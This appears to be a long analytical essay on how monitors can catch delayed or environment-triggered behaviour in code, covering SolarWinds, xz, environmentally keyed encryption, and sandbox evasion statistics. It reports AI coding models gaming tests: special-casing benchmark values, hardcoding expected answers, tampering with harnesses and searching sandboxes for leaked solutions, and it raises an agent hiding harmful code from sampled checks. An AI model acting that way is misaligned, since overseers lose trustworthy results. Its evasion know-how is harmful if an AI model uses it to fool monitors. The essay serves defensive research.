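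One package, whose name was a misspelling of the popular *yargs*, lacked the malware files, and SafeDep thinks the attackers probably forgot to include them. The malware also had a function for destroying the victim's files, but it was switched off. Socket, quoted by The Hacker News, took such switches as a sign that the attackers were still developing the malware. Its quick discovery is therefore weak evidence about how well a finished version would avoid detection.

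The second stage was also difficult to catch in production. CrowdStrike examined 14 of its behaviours as possible triggers for an alarm. Only nine produced a usable signal, and only two were reliable enough for customer alerts. Build systems also routinely publish packages and change repositories, and AI coding assistants also run commands and edit settings. The delay made detection harder still, because a company may have deleted its record of the installation before the harmful behaviour begins.

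### SolarWinds, xz and permission from outside

The people behind the SolarWinds backdoor used a longer delay and combined it with other methods. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. According to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), several Orion updates from March to May 2020 contained the backdoor and carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. Victims included governments and technology companies in North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East.

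According to *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020), one of Orion's routine background tasks repeatedly started the backdoor. Each time, the backdoor compared the current date with its file's date and stopped unless a randomly chosen period of 12 to 14 days had passed. It then checked for analysis tools and for membership of a corporate network. It also stopped if the network's name matched an entry on a built-in list, which the researchers suspect referred to SolarWinds' internal networks. If they are right, a test in the company's laboratories would have revealed no harmful behaviour, however long it ran.

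Even on a machine that passed all these checks, the backdoor first entered a passive mode. It looked up internet names under a domain that the attackers controlled, sometimes pausing for up to nine hours between lookups. The early lookups contained the encoded name of the victim's network, so the attackers could identify it. Their server replied with an ordinary-looking internet address. Depending on the address's range, the backdoor kept waiting, became active or switched itself off permanently. It accepted commands to transfer files or start programs only in active mode.

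A three-week test on a convincing corporate network might therefore have recorded only some odd lookups. The tester would have seen more only if the attackers had selected the test machine, and they had little reason to select one with an unfamiliar name. Eckels and colleagues believe that the backdoor's checks of its environment helped it escape detection for seven months. The lookups were still a lead, because Orion didn't need that domain to manage a network.

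The backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, carried out only commands signed with the attacker's private key. A tester could have tried login messages for years without producing a valid signature. The attacker spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer of the project and in early 2024 hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The build process added this code only when somebody was building an installable package for certain common types of Linux system. Once installed, the backdoor became active only inside the server program that handles remote logins, and it stayed inactive under some conditions typical of debugging. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March 2024 without triggering it, after noticing that logins took about half a second too long.

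### Payloads that only the target can decrypt

The SANDWORM_MODE packages also encrypted their second stage. The malware had to decrypt it on any developer's computer, so the attackers included the key, split into two parts that the program combined when needed. SafeDep found both parts, and a patient analyst can read any payload that includes its own key in the same way.

*Environmental Key Generation Towards Clueless Agents*, a 1998 paper by James Riordan and Bruce Schneier, describes a way to encrypt part of a program without storing the key in it. The program derives the key from something it finds in its surroundings. Until it reaches the right place, it cannot decrypt that part, and nobody who examines the program can tell what the encrypted part does.

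In one version, the author encrypts the payload with a key derived from a fact about the target, *N*, such as the name of a folder. The key is *K* = *H*(*N*), where *H* is a one-way hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The program stores the check value *M* = *H*(*H*(*N*)), but not *N* or *K*. On each machine, it reads the corresponding fact, hashes it twice and compares the result with *M*. If they match, hashing the fact once gives the key. If they don't, the payload stays encrypted. The tester can see *M* and the whole procedure, but cannot work backwards from *M* to *K*.

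Gauss, a spying program that the security company Kaspersky reported in 2012, contained an encrypted payload that would unlock only on a computer with particular folder names. It combined the names of folders on the infected computer and hashed the result ten thousand times to produce the decryption key. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations without success, then published the encrypted data and asked cryptographers for help, but the payload remained unread for years.

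How well the method works depends on how hard *N* is to guess. Suppose the key comes from two folder names, each with a million plausible values. There are 10<sup>12</sup> pairs, and each pair takes ten thousand hashes, so a tester must compute 10<sup>16</sup> hashes. Hardware that computes a hundred billion a second would need a little over a day. With a third folder name that also has a million plausible values, the search would take about 3,000 years.

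A monitor that finds a branch hidden behind a date or count can expose the harmful behaviour by forcing the branch to run. If the harmful code is encrypted, forced execution can still make the program enter the decryption routine, but without the right key the routine produces only noise.

Unlike Kaspersky, a company that checks its own agent's code has the target machine, so it can give the sandbox the same folder names, machine names and settings as production, most of which are not secret. The agent also has to know the value that will unlock the payload in order to encrypt it. If the company has never shown it the production password, the agent cannot lock a payload to that password unless it gets the password from somebody else. The company can therefore start from a record of what the agent has seen. Neither measure helps against a design like the one in xz, where permission comes from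 a private key that exists nowhere in the company.

### Longer runs and faster clocks

Monitors can test for longer to catch delayed behaviour, but this burdens them far more than it burdens the code's author. At the 100,000 outside changes a day that OpenAI's reviewer handled, five-minute tests would keep about 350 sandboxes busy at any moment, while 96-hour tests would need 400,000. Every change would also reach its users four days late. The code's author can outlast the longer test by changing one number in the code to extend the delay, and the SolarWinds attackers had already chosen a delay three times as long as 96 hours.

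Long runs make more sense for a small number of programs with access to valuable systems. For the rest, a staged release, in which a few production machines run the code first, can extend observation without delaying all use of the code.

Speeding up the sandbox's clock takes far fewer resources than waiting. The sandbox can cut short any request to sleep, as four of the 32 in Küchler and colleagues' survey did. Malware authors responded years ago. McAfee's *Evolution of Malware Sandbox Evasion Tactics* describes families such as Kovter, which read a system timer to check whether the expected time had passed. Another family, Cutwail, called useless system functions. Such work is harder for a sandbox to skip than a pause, which it can shorten without affecting the program.

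The long delays in SANDWORM_MODE and SolarWinds relied on comparing dates, so cutting pauses short would not have shortened them. A tester could instead have installed the software, moved the clock forward by 15 days and started the software again. The clock has to be changed after installation because changing it earlier also changes the date on the installed files. Moving the clock forward would have met the condition for SANDWORM_MODE's second stage and got past the first check in SolarWinds, but the SolarWinds code would still have needed to pass its network checks and get the attackers' permission.

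The monitor could repeat the backup script's five-minute test with the clock set to each day of the coming year. That takes about 30 hours of sandbox time, which can run in parallel, and it covers most simple delays and dates. It also triggers the deletion branch if the test account keeps the archives from one simulated night to the next. The method fails if the script reads a clock outside the sandbox. Some certificates and passwords will also expire on the simulated dates, causing errors that may be unrelated to the submitted code.

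### Wider inputs

Moving the clock does not set off a trigger that depends on a customer number or on a function call that the test never makes. For these, the monitor can find which lines did not run during the test and look for inputs that reach them. A standard coverage tool will list those lines if the monitor has the script's source code. In the original backup test, the list would have included the deletion branch and the restore function. Adding one archive dated forty days ago is enough to run the deletion branch, and a trial restore runs the restore function.

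Searching for inputs that make every line run is probably the improvement that takes the least work for short scripts. It gets harder as programs grow, because the monitor has to cause each of the many rare failures that a large program handles. Some inputs are also hard to find. If the script stores a hash of the chosen customer number, the monitor can try all ten million numbers in seconds, but it cannot try every possible signature for a check like the one in xz.

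A test that runs every line can still miss some behaviour. Suppose the script uploads the archive to whatever address its downloaded settings contain. In the test, the settings contain the proper address and every line runs. If the settings change in production, the same lines can send the database elsewhere. The monitor would have to vary the settings as well, or require the company to fix the permitted addresses in advance.

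### Refusing what the monitor cannot read

If a monitor cannot decrypt part of a submission, it can reject the submission without establishing what that part does. A backup script, for example, has no need for a large block of encrypted code. The agent then has to supply a readable version. Raj's account of SANDWORM_MODE supports this approach because the obfuscation meant to hide the malware was one of the strongest reasons to flag it. The rule also works against a payload that decrypts only on its target, which a sandbox cannot decrypt however long it runs.

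It is hard to decide which unreadable data counts as unexplained, because legitimate software also contains images, compressed data and JavaScript that developers have shortened to save space. The xz attacker hid malicious code in compressed test files, which a compression project naturally needs. A monitor can ask for the source used to make each such file and rebuild the file itself. It can also refuse any submission that turns data into code and runs it, whether the data came with the submission or from the internet. Both rules will reject some legitimate work, though an AI agent can usually rewrite a rejected script in minutes.

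Even a simple rule is useful only if the scanner applies it reliably. By September 2026, npm was holding each new package for 5 to 15 minutes while an automated system examined it. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that four packages carrying a known worm still got through. The payload was identical to one researchers had documented in May, so comparing its hash with a list of known malware would have caught it.

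A monitor also cannot reject a payload that nobody has submitted yet. Alongside the 19 malicious packages, The Hacker News lists four "sleeper" packages from the SANDWORM_MODE campaign that had no malicious features, so a clean result for any of them would have been correct. The attackers could have added the malware in a later update. Approval therefore has to apply only to the exact version that the monitor tested and lapse if any part of it changes.

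## AI-written code that adapts to its test

The people behind SANDWORM_MODE and SolarWinds wrote their triggers to hide something, but an AI agent can produce a similar branch without that aim by repeatedly revising a program to score higher on the same test.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measured how often three AI models wrote code that adapted to its test when they tried to speed up programs for graphics processors (GPUs).

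### Sixty-five searches for a faster program

Gallego tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on ten tasks from scientific computing, such as simulating waves or molecules, and twelve from cryptography. All the programs were in Metal, the language for Apple's graphics chips. Very little Metal code of either kind exists for models to learn from, so they could not easily reuse known solutions.

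Each search started from a simple working program and lasted 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model received the task description, the best program so far and the results of its last attempt, and wrote a new version. The test harness checked the new version's output and timed it on three configurations, which are sets of values the program reads when it runs, such as the problem size or the prime used in its arithmetic.

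If *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub> and *f*<sub>3</sub> are the fractions of the hardware's maximum speed that the program reached on the three configurations, its score was

*S* = (*f*<sub>1</sub> × *f*<sub>2</sub> × *f*<sub>3</sub>)<sup>1/3</sup>,

or zero if any output was wrong. A new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher. After the last round, the harness ran the winning program on a held-out configuration, and the model never saw the result.

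The prompt described how the harness calculated the score and required programs to work with whatever values they read. It did not encourage the models to exploit the test.

Of the 65 completed searches, 53 produced a program at least 5% faster than the original on the tested configurations. On the held-out configuration, 37 of these programs were also at least 5% faster, and the other 16 (30%) were not. Some of the 37 were much faster. GPT-5.5 made one cryptographic program 46 times faster in testing and 27 times faster on a held-out configuration that used a different number system.

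### A branch for the benchmark case

One of the 16 came from a task called sumcheck, a cryptographic procedure that lets one computer convince another that it has added up a very long list correctly. Each item in the list is a product of *d* numbers. The three tested configurations all had *d* = 2 and differed only in list length. The held-out configuration had *d* = 3 and used a different number system.

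In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a branch for *d* = 2, which the model called "the benchmark case" in its reply. The branch ran a short calculation with three multiplications and no loop, while all other values used a general loop that the feedback had given the model no reason to improve. The finished program was 8.14 times as fast as the original on the tested configurations, but 0.90 times as fast on the held-out one.

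This is environment-aware code. The cue is the value of *d*, the trigger is any value other than 2, and the payload is a slow calculation. The task description forbade programs with configuration values built in as constants, a rule meant to prevent something similar. Opus's program complied because it read *d* at run time and only then compared it with 2.

The model did not need the branch to get a good score. GPT-5.5's program for the same task was 10.1 times as fast as the original in testing and still 4.28 times as fast on the held-out configuration.

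Gallego repeated the Opus search once. The new program was 5.3 times as fast in testing and 0.89 times as fast on the held-out configuration, almost the same slowdown as before. Unlike the first program, it had no branch for *d* = 2. The task required programs to support two number systems, and this time the model had sped up multiplication only in the one that the harness tested. Banning comparisons with *d* in response to the first program would not have caught the second.

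### Why sixteen improvements did not transfer

Gallego had an AI auditor, Claude Fable 5, read the full record of each search to find the causes. The auditor had to support every verdict with specific code or measurements, which a person could check.

It attributed nine of the 16 failures to configuration fingerprints, meaning that the program's behaviour depended on which configuration it was running. All nine programs still gave correct results on the held-out configuration. Seven of them ran at between 0.88 and 1.01 times the original speed, so they had lost their improvement but were not much slower than the original. The other two were much slower. GPT-5.5's program for a three-dimensional Fourier transform used a fast method for known sizes and a far less efficient one for the rest, so it ran at 0.23 times the original speed on the held-out configuration.

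The other slow program, by Opus, had no branch. Opus had rewritten a multiplication routine to use a small table of precomputed values. In the tested configurations, each thread contained three copies of the routine, and the program ran well. The held-out configuration needed fifteen copies, more than the processor's fastest memory could hold, and speed dropped to 0.34 times the original. Opus never mentioned the held-out mode in its notes from the ten rounds. Gallego recommends searching programs for comparisons with configuration values, which takes seconds and would have found every explicit branch but not the problem in this program.

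Two programs gave wrong results when they ran code that the tests had never run. Gemini's program was 36.5 times as fast as the original in testing, but a constant it contained for the untested number system was off by 5 in about nine billion, which made the output wrong. GPT-5.5 wrote the same constant correctly. The second program, by Opus, had separate versions for problems with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and sent every other size to the 32-dimension version, including the held-out problem, which had 24 dimensions.

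Three failures came from strategies that suited the test data too closely. One cryptographic task sorts points into many buckets. The points were spread evenly in the tests, but in the held-out data a single bucket received about 38% of them. Gemini's program assigned one worker to each bucket, so one worker was overloaded while most had little to do, and the improvement fell from 6.87 times to 1.02 times. The program did not check for any known test value.

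The scoring formula encouraged another of these three. It multiplies the speeds on the three tested grids, so a large gain on one can offset losses on the others. Opus's program for simulating magnetism ran at 0.96 times the original's speed on the two larger grids, but its overall score was still 1.13 times the original's. It must therefore have run almost 1.6 times as fast as the original on the smallest grid.

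The last two failures were benign. In one, the original program already ran at 97% of the hardware's maximum speed on the held-out configuration, which left little room for improvement.

The 30% figure is imprecise. Gallego used one type of chip and ran one search for each combination of model and task. Even if the 53 results were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 44%. One program that failed to transfer came from a task on which a repeat search found no improvement. The classification also depends partly on judgement. A second AI auditor, which did not see the first one's verdicts, chose the same category in 15 of 21 cases and agreed in 18 on whether the program had gamed the test.

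### Removing the disclosed settings

Three of the twelve cryptographic task descriptions mistakenly revealed the held-out configuration. One gave two possible values for a parameter: 3329, which the tests used, and 8380417, which the held-out run used. GPT-5.5 wrote a separate fast routine for each value, and its program passed at 4.08 times the original speed. Four winning programs contained a branch for a held-out configuration disclosed in the description. They are counted among the 37 successes, so the 30% failure rate does not include them.

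Gallego then reran the three tasks with all three models, once with the original descriptions and once with the held-out settings removed from them. With the original descriptions, four of the nine programs had a branch written for the held-out configuration. All four branches disappeared when the settings were removed.

One new branch replaced them. GPT-5.5 wrote routines for a range of standard sizes that happened to include the held-out size. The branch did no harm, because every routine was fast and the program ran 20.8 times as fast as the original on the held-out configuration. But it shows that keeping a setting secret is of little use if the setting comes from a short public list.

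The effect on speed is harder to interpret. Seven of the nine programs passed the held-out run with the original descriptions, and eight passed with the edited ones. In the task with the two numbers, GPT-5.5's held-out speed fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 when the second number was removed from the description, and Gallego concludes that disclosing that number had hidden a failure to generalise. The other two models improved on the same task, Opus from a wrong result to 2.29 and Gemini from 0.54 to 2.17. Some of these changes could be chance because there was only one search in each condition, so the disappearance of all four branches is stronger evidence.

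Gallego advises choosing held-out settings that a model cannot list in advance, and supports this with a mathematical bound on how far repeated feedback can inflate a score. In two of the scientific tasks, the models had written branches for grid sizes that were powers of two, such as 256 and 1,024. The held-out runs exposed these branches only because the runs used sizes of 192 and 1,536. A test that checked only for correct output would have missed all nine configuration fingerprints.

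### Exploiting the harness

A GPU program can also get a high score by exploiting a mistake in the harness. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used benchmark for GPU programs, lists several tricks that models have found. One program did no work, but the harness marked it correct because it checked an area of memory that still held the reference program's answer. Another trick was to run the calculation in one queue of work while the harness timed a different one.

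The lab suggests checking results against the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion operations. An NVIDIA H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion such operations a second, so any program that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds has not done the full multiplication. This check catches impossible speeds however the program achieved them, but misses tricks that produce a believable speed.

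Such tricks are common enough to affect results. Researchers at NVIDIA ran an AI agent on 235 GPU tasks and flagged 14.5% of its submissions as attempts to game the evaluation (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026, *SOL-ExecBench*). They used what they learned to strengthen their harness.

The program that did no work never checked where it was running, so it would do nothing in production too. Its output would be wrong there, because no reference program would have left the right answer in memory.

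### Special cases and altered tests

Agents that write ordinary software have similar opportunities. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents a folder for each of 154 hard programming problems. Each folder contained the problem, a script that ran the tests, and a file with most of the tests and their expected answers. The agents could read and edit everything in the folder. The researchers held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

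Three commercial coding agents with models from 2025 were tested on 154 problems. On the 145 with fair tests, Claude Code wrote expected answers into its program three times, OpenAI's Codex did so once, and Google's Gemini CLI never did, though it once altered the test script. The other nine problems had faulty or overly strict tests, which rejected some valid answers. Codex wrote in the expected answers on four of those nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference between the two groups suggests that these agents cheated mostly when an honest solution could not pass.

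The held-out tests worked fairly well. On the problems with fair tests, no program with built-in answers passed both the visible and the held-out tests. But three of Claude Code's programs passed both with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem, because the held-out tests had the same gaps as the visible ones. AI judges that read the code did better than the held-out tests. GPT-5 raised one false alarm on these problems and, as far as the researchers know, missed nothing. The researchers expect judges to do worse on large codebases.

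Gabor and colleagues also tested newer models and found that successive reasoning models from Anthropic cheated less, but they found no clear trend across all developers. They caution that newer models may instead cheat on problems harder than the ones they tested.

Cheating was far more common in a model that was still in training. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team reviewed its model's attempts at software tasks. The model fitted its code too closely to the visible tests in 30.00% of attempts, tampered with the harness in 8.25%, and wrote its changes with the evaluator in mind in 8.78%.

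Tampering with the harness did not seem to help. Attempts that did so passed 41.47% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all attempts. This may be because the team had already closed several known loopholes, or because the model tampered mostly when it was failing anyway.

The team then used a second system to monitor each attempt and penalise shortcuts during training. On three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed using a detected shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and honest passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. However, the same system supplied the penalties and the measurements, so the model could have learned shortcuts that the system misclassified as honest passes.

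Benchmark designers now expect such behaviour. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) rebuilds each program from its source code, runs it under an account that cannot read the expected answers, and changes values in well-known public tests so that memorised answers fail. The detectors in *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, check for changes to which tests run, markers that make the harness skip a test, and new tests that cannot fail.

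### Submissions that pass but do not meet the requirements

Even when an agent leaves the tests alone, a passing program may not do what the task asked. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 4,487 submissions that had passed the official tests of five software benchmarks. An AI auditor compared each submission's code with the task description and wrote new tests for requirements that the code seemed to miss. It kept a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it. A second AI agent then checked that the task had asked for the tested behaviour.

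Of the 4,487 submissions, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of these new tests. The figure shows how much a fixed set of tests can miss, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. It includes honest oversights, so it does not measure how often agents gamed a test. The rate was 43.5% on DeepSWE, a benchmark whose designers wrote its tests by hand to avoid this kind of weakness.

One task involved Open Library, a website that catalogues books. Users can attach notes to a book, and these notes may conflict when the site merges two records. The code had to preserve the conflicting notes and return a count of the failures. GPT-5.6's submission cancelled the whole operation at the first conflict and always reported one failure. This count matched the official test, which contained only one conflict, but would be wrong for any merge with more. The submission also left behind notes that could have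 been moved without trouble. Yao and colleagues do not claim that the model did this deliberately, and they point out that the task description gave an example with "one failure".

In another submission, which is harder to excuse, the task required compressed data smaller than a comparison file. The program cut off the end of the data until it was small enough, and a comment in the code gave the reason as forcing the size down. The official test compared only the sizes, so the submission passed, although nobody could have decompressed the result. A backup script could pass the same way if the monitor checked that an archive existed but never tried to restore it.

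### Searching a sandbox for the answer

An agent can also try to find the answer instead of working it out. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models three attempts at each of 20 tasks from large open-source projects: Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler toolkit LLVM. The projects' developers had already solved these tasks, so solutions existed in later versions of the public code.

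Gui removed every trace of those later versions from the sandbox, blocked the network and allowed the agents only to read files and propose a solution. Nearly every model still looked for an answer, though there was none to find. They usually started with honest work and began to search when they got stuck, more often on harder tasks. They first looked for later versions in the project's history, then for deleted versions in Git's internal storage, and finally searched the rest of the disk.

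The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only recorded search was for installed software packages, during a task about a broken build configuration. Gui considers the search ordinary engineering. The study does not include OpenAI's models because they were not compatible with Gui's software.

Some of the other recorded searches may also have been innocent, because Gui's categories include listing the folders where a system keeps its libraries. The models' written reasoning is stronger evidence than the searches. While working on a bug in Linux's networking code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that it was probably in a benchmark. It reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a whole project and rewind it to an earlier version, so the fix might still be there. It looked for deleted versions, tested the network connection and searched the disk for a second copy of the source code. When all of this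 failed, it proposed its own fix.

Gui believes that the models learned to search during training, in environments that leaked their answers. The study did not vary the models' training, so it cannot confirm this, but the Qwen Team's figures show how it could happen. Attempts in which Qwen's model retrieved an existing solution passed 72.34% of the time, compared with an average of 59.99%, so training that rewarded only passing the tests would have reinforced the habit.

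### Sensing by the program and inference by its author

DeepSeek's model inferred that it was in a test before it had chosen what to write. The sumcheck program that Opus wrote instead checks the value of *d* every time it runs, so a monitor needs different defences against the two.

If a program checks at run time whether it is being tested, the same code behaves differently when the cue it checks for changes. The monitor can change the cue and compare the results, or look for the check in the source code. It can also make the cue the same in the sandbox and production, so the program can't use it to distinguish them.

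None of this helps with the Open Library submission, which doesn't check where it is running. It always reports one failure, and the official test happened to include a case with a single conflict, where that was correct. The code would have passed the same test in a perfect copy of the production system. The monitor needs more varied test cases and should reveal as little as possible about them.

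An agent can also combine the two, as Opus did. It knew from the task and the feedback that *d* was always 2 in the tests, and it wrote a program that checked for that value. An agent that receives detailed test reports can learn from them what the sandbox looks like, whereas malware authors have to guess when a sandbox is unfamiliar. If a report on the backup script mentions that the test database held 50 customers, the agent's next version can check for that number, which will probably never occur in production.

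The distinction between the two is not always clear. The program that slowed to 0.34 times its original speed never compared anything with a test value, but its behaviour still depended on the configuration, because the configuration determined how many copies of the multiplication routine it needed.

An agent that suspects a test might also submit harmless code and save the harmful version for when it expects no check. The clean result would then be correct, but it would be weak evidence about the agent's other work. This is mainly a risk for companies that test a sample of submissions and trust the rest, because testing every submission and running only the exact version tested largely protects against it.

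### Slow programs and wrong answers

None of the programs described above hid deliberately harmful behavior from its test. The models adapted their code to the tests without being told to, which usually resulted in poor performance and at worst in a wrong answer or unusable data. Opus also disclosed its special-case branch in its reply to the harness.

These studies cannot show whether a deployed agent has ever planted code that does harm only outside a test. Their evidence comes from benchmarks and training, where researchers looked for models that tried to get a better score. To find sabotage, researchers would have to examine code that agents wrote for real users and look for behaviour that does nothing to improve a score.

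Code that adapts to its test by accident can still do damage. A company that used Gemini's program, in which a constant was off by 5, would have a cryptographic tool that ran 36.5 times as fast as the old one but gave wrong results in the untested number system. Nobody planned the error, but a clean result on the tested configurations would have hidden it as effectively as a deliberate trigger.

Gallego's programs were easier to catch than a deliberate design would be. They checked for the tested values and sent everything else to the neglected branch, so one unfamiliar configuration was often enough to expose them. Volkswagen's software instead treated doubtful cases as tests. If an agent with something to hide wrote code that did the same, the code would probably pass a test on a held-out configuration too.

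## How often real malware depends on its environment

Malware collections contain millions of programs written to do harm, which benchmark studies mostly lack. Researchers can run these programs and count how many check where they are running, but their results have varied widely. In 2009, Bayer and others found tricks aimed at their own sandbox in 0.03% of about 900,000 samples. In 2012, Branco and others found checks for virtual machines in 81.4% of 883 samples. In *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021), Maffia, Nisi and colleagues attribute such contradictions to small collections and unclear methods, and set out to measure many techniques in the same way over several years.

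### Fifty-three techniques in 183,340 programs

Maffia and colleagues built a tool that monitors a Windows program as it runs and recognises 53 publicly documented evasion techniques. Programs often stop when they detect analysis, which would hide any later checks, so the tool also gives them false answers. For example, if a program asks to sleep for an hour, the tool shortens the pause and adds the skipped time to the clock readings the program receives.

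The researchers ran 183,340 programs for five minutes each. These included 20,000 malware samples for each year from 2016 to 2020, 69,700 recent samples from 697 malware families, 3,769 samples from targeted attacks and 9,871 harmless programs. Of the 2016 malware that started, 32.0% used at least one technique. The share was 40.4% in 2020, and all of the rise came after 2018. The share was 29.6% for targeted attacks and 8.4% for harmless programs, though half of the harmless programs failed to start, mostly because of missing libraries.

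The 40.4% figure overestimates how much malware looks for a sandbox. The most common technique in the yearly samples was erasing the program's own header from memory, which makes the program harder to copy for study but doesn't check its surroundings. About 80% of recent evasive samples used tricks against debuggers, which let a person pause a program and examine it step by step. A monitor that only runs submitted code may not use a debugger.

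In other ways the figure is too low. It covers only known techniques, and the researchers left out the four most common ones because harmless programs use them too.

### Signs that ordinary programs share

Malware can use any of the four techniques to recognise a sandbox: reading the time since the computer started, asking the processor whether a hypervisor is present, reading the mouse position, and counting the processors. In every group of programs, including the harmless ones, more than half read the time since start-up, more than half checked for a hypervisor, and more than a fifth used each of the other two techniques.

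Maffia and colleagues tested whether programs acted on the answers by running 10,000 samples that used common techniques twice each, once with the disguise on and once with an answer that should reveal the analysis. About 92% of samples behaved the same way both times for the four shared signs, but only 4% did for three debugger checks.

The four signs also have harmless uses. Programs read the time since start-up to estimate how long a task will take, the mouse position to place a menu, and the number of processors to divide up work. Microsoft's C++ compiler inserts the instruction that can reveal a hypervisor, so a developer may not know it is there. Leaving out the four signs was reasonable, but about 8% of the samples did change their behaviour, so the totals exclude some real evasion.

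This result carries over to AI-written code fairly directly, because it concerns ordinary software. Suppose 100 of 100,000 submissions are malicious, and submitted code uses the remaining 49 techniques as often as the Windows programs did. A monitor that flags every use would flag about 40 malicious submissions and 8,400 harmless ones, so it has to look at what the code does with what it learns about its environment.

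### Why checks for virtual machines declined

In 2016 and 2017, the most common technique in the yearly samples was checking whether the network card carried the manufacturer code of VirtualBox, a program for running virtual machines. This check fell to eighth place in 2018 and out of the top 20 by 2020. Only about a fifth of recent evasive samples looked for a virtual machine in any of the ways counted, which would be roughly 8% of all the 2020 malware.

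Maffia and colleagues suggest that malware authors stopped checking for virtual machines because companies had moved their servers onto them, so avoiding them meant losing valuable victims. Garfinkel and colleagues had predicted this in 2007.

The timing fits this explanation, but the study did not test it. Checks for a small disk or little memory also became rarer, and virtual servers do not obviously explain that. The decline does not cover the simplest check, querying the processor for a hypervisor, because that was one of the four excluded signs.

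### The same program on many computers

A sandbox run shows what a program did once, on one machine. In *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (2021), Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues measured how much the same program's behavior varies on real computers. They used an antivirus company's records of 7.6 million runs in 2018 on 5.4 million Windows machines belonging to its customers. The customers had started the programs themselves, and the company did not yet know which ones were harmful. The researchers labelled the programs a year later, using the verdicts of many antivirus products. Among programs that had run on at least ten machines, they found 2,424 malicious and 22,443 harmless ones. The rest were unwanted but less harmful than malware.

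For each run, the researchers counted actions such as creating a file or changing a system setting. They then sorted each program's runs by this count and calculated the interquartile range, which is the value three-quarters of the way up the list minus the value a quarter of the way up.

AutoPico, a tool for pirating Windows software, created two files in six of its 62 runs, four files in 52, and between 17 and 20 files in the other four. The first and third quartiles are both 4, so the interquartile range is 0. The standard deviation is 3.67, mostly because of the four runs that created at least 17 files.

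The Ramnit worm had an interquartile range of 34. It tries to gain administrator rights, creating many mutexes in the process, only when it runs under an ordinary user account on a vulnerable version of Windows 7. At least a quarter of its runs met these conditions, which was enough to shift one of the quartiles. Ramnit's behaviour here depends heavily on its environment, but for a reason unrelated to sandboxes.

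The median range across machines was 59 actions for malware and 8 for harmless programs. The paper's introduction describes this as six times as much variation, though these medians give a ratio of more than seven. The ratio was larger for file creation, with medians of about 34 and 2.

A low range does not rule out a hidden trigger. AutoPico behaved differently in ten of its 62 runs and still scored zero. A program whose payload started on one machine in ten would also score zero. The researchers chose the measure because it ignores crashes and other accidents, which makes sense for describing typical behaviour. When they tried wider ranges, which include more of the unusual runs, malware still varied more than other programs overall but was harder to tell apart from them.

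A high range also does not show that a program is evading analysis. The owner's clicks, the version of Windows and the state of a remote server can all change what a program does, and the researchers did not try to separate these causes from evasion.

### How many machines are enough

Avllazagaj and colleagues also asked how many machines an analyst needs. They took distinctive file names from a malware sample's runs on a few machines and checked whether those names would identify its runs elsewhere. Names from one machine matched 82% of the other runs on average, and names from three machines matched about 90%, after which more machines added little. Gains leveled off at four machines for the commands that malware issued and at seven for the folders it used.

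These numbers are encouraging for someone who wants to recognise a known program, since one familiar file name is enough. A monitor has to find out everything a new program might do, which is harder. The researchers needed 39 runs to see every distinctive file name for 90% of the malware, even though they counted the most informative runs first. They also ignored names that appeared on only one machine, so a payload that ran just once might not have been counted.

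Rerunning a program on the same machine three or four weeks later revealed some new behaviour, but less than running it on a different machine. The machines also have to differ from one another. The study used the computers of unrelated people, which vary more than seven copies of one sandbox image would.

### Detectors trained on sandbox records

Many security products use machine learning to recognise malware from its actions, and researchers usually train and test these detectors on sandbox records. Kaya, Chen and colleagues, in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, tested three published designs on the records that Avllazagaj and colleagues had analysed. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless programs. Detectors trained on records from a sandbox caught about 95% of malware in that sandbox but at best about 17% on real computers.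 Training on records from real computers raised the 17% to about 49%.

Even the 17% is probably too high, because the researchers chose the detectors' settings based on their results on the real-computer test. When they chose the settings using a second sandbox, as a developer without customer data might, the best result was 14.2%.

Part of the loss comes from which malware reaches the detector, rather than from the environment. On a customer's computer, simpler checks handle the easy cases first, so the detector receives only the cases they couldn't resolve. To measure this effect, Kaya and colleagues changed the mix of malware families in the sandbox test to match the mix on real computers. Detection fell from 93.2% to 63.2%, although every record still came from the sandbox.

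Detectors had also learned peculiarities of the sandbox. In one sandbox, a Spotify file name appeared in the records of 3% of the training samples, all of them malware. On real computers, it appeared in the records of 0.2% of samples, none of them malware. The file name apparently came from an application already installed in the sandbox. The researchers found more than 100 such false clues.

Malware that recognises a sandbox often exits early to evade detection and leaves a very short record, so the detectors learned to treat short records as suspicious. This worked in the sandbox, but on real computers short records were no more likely than longer ones to come from malware.

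Harmless programs also behaved differently across environments. The launcher for the game platform Roblox either downloads files or starts a game, depending on what the user clicks. It didn't start a game in either sandbox, and in one it created a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet access. Training a detector on those records gives it no examples of the program's normal use.

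The fall from 95% to 17% measures what happens when a detector is trained in one environment and used in another, not how often sandboxed checks miss malware. This result matters most to a company that wants to use its sandbox records to build an alarm for production. The evidence is limited because the real-computer records came from one antivirus company in 2018 and the test included only about 400 malware samples.

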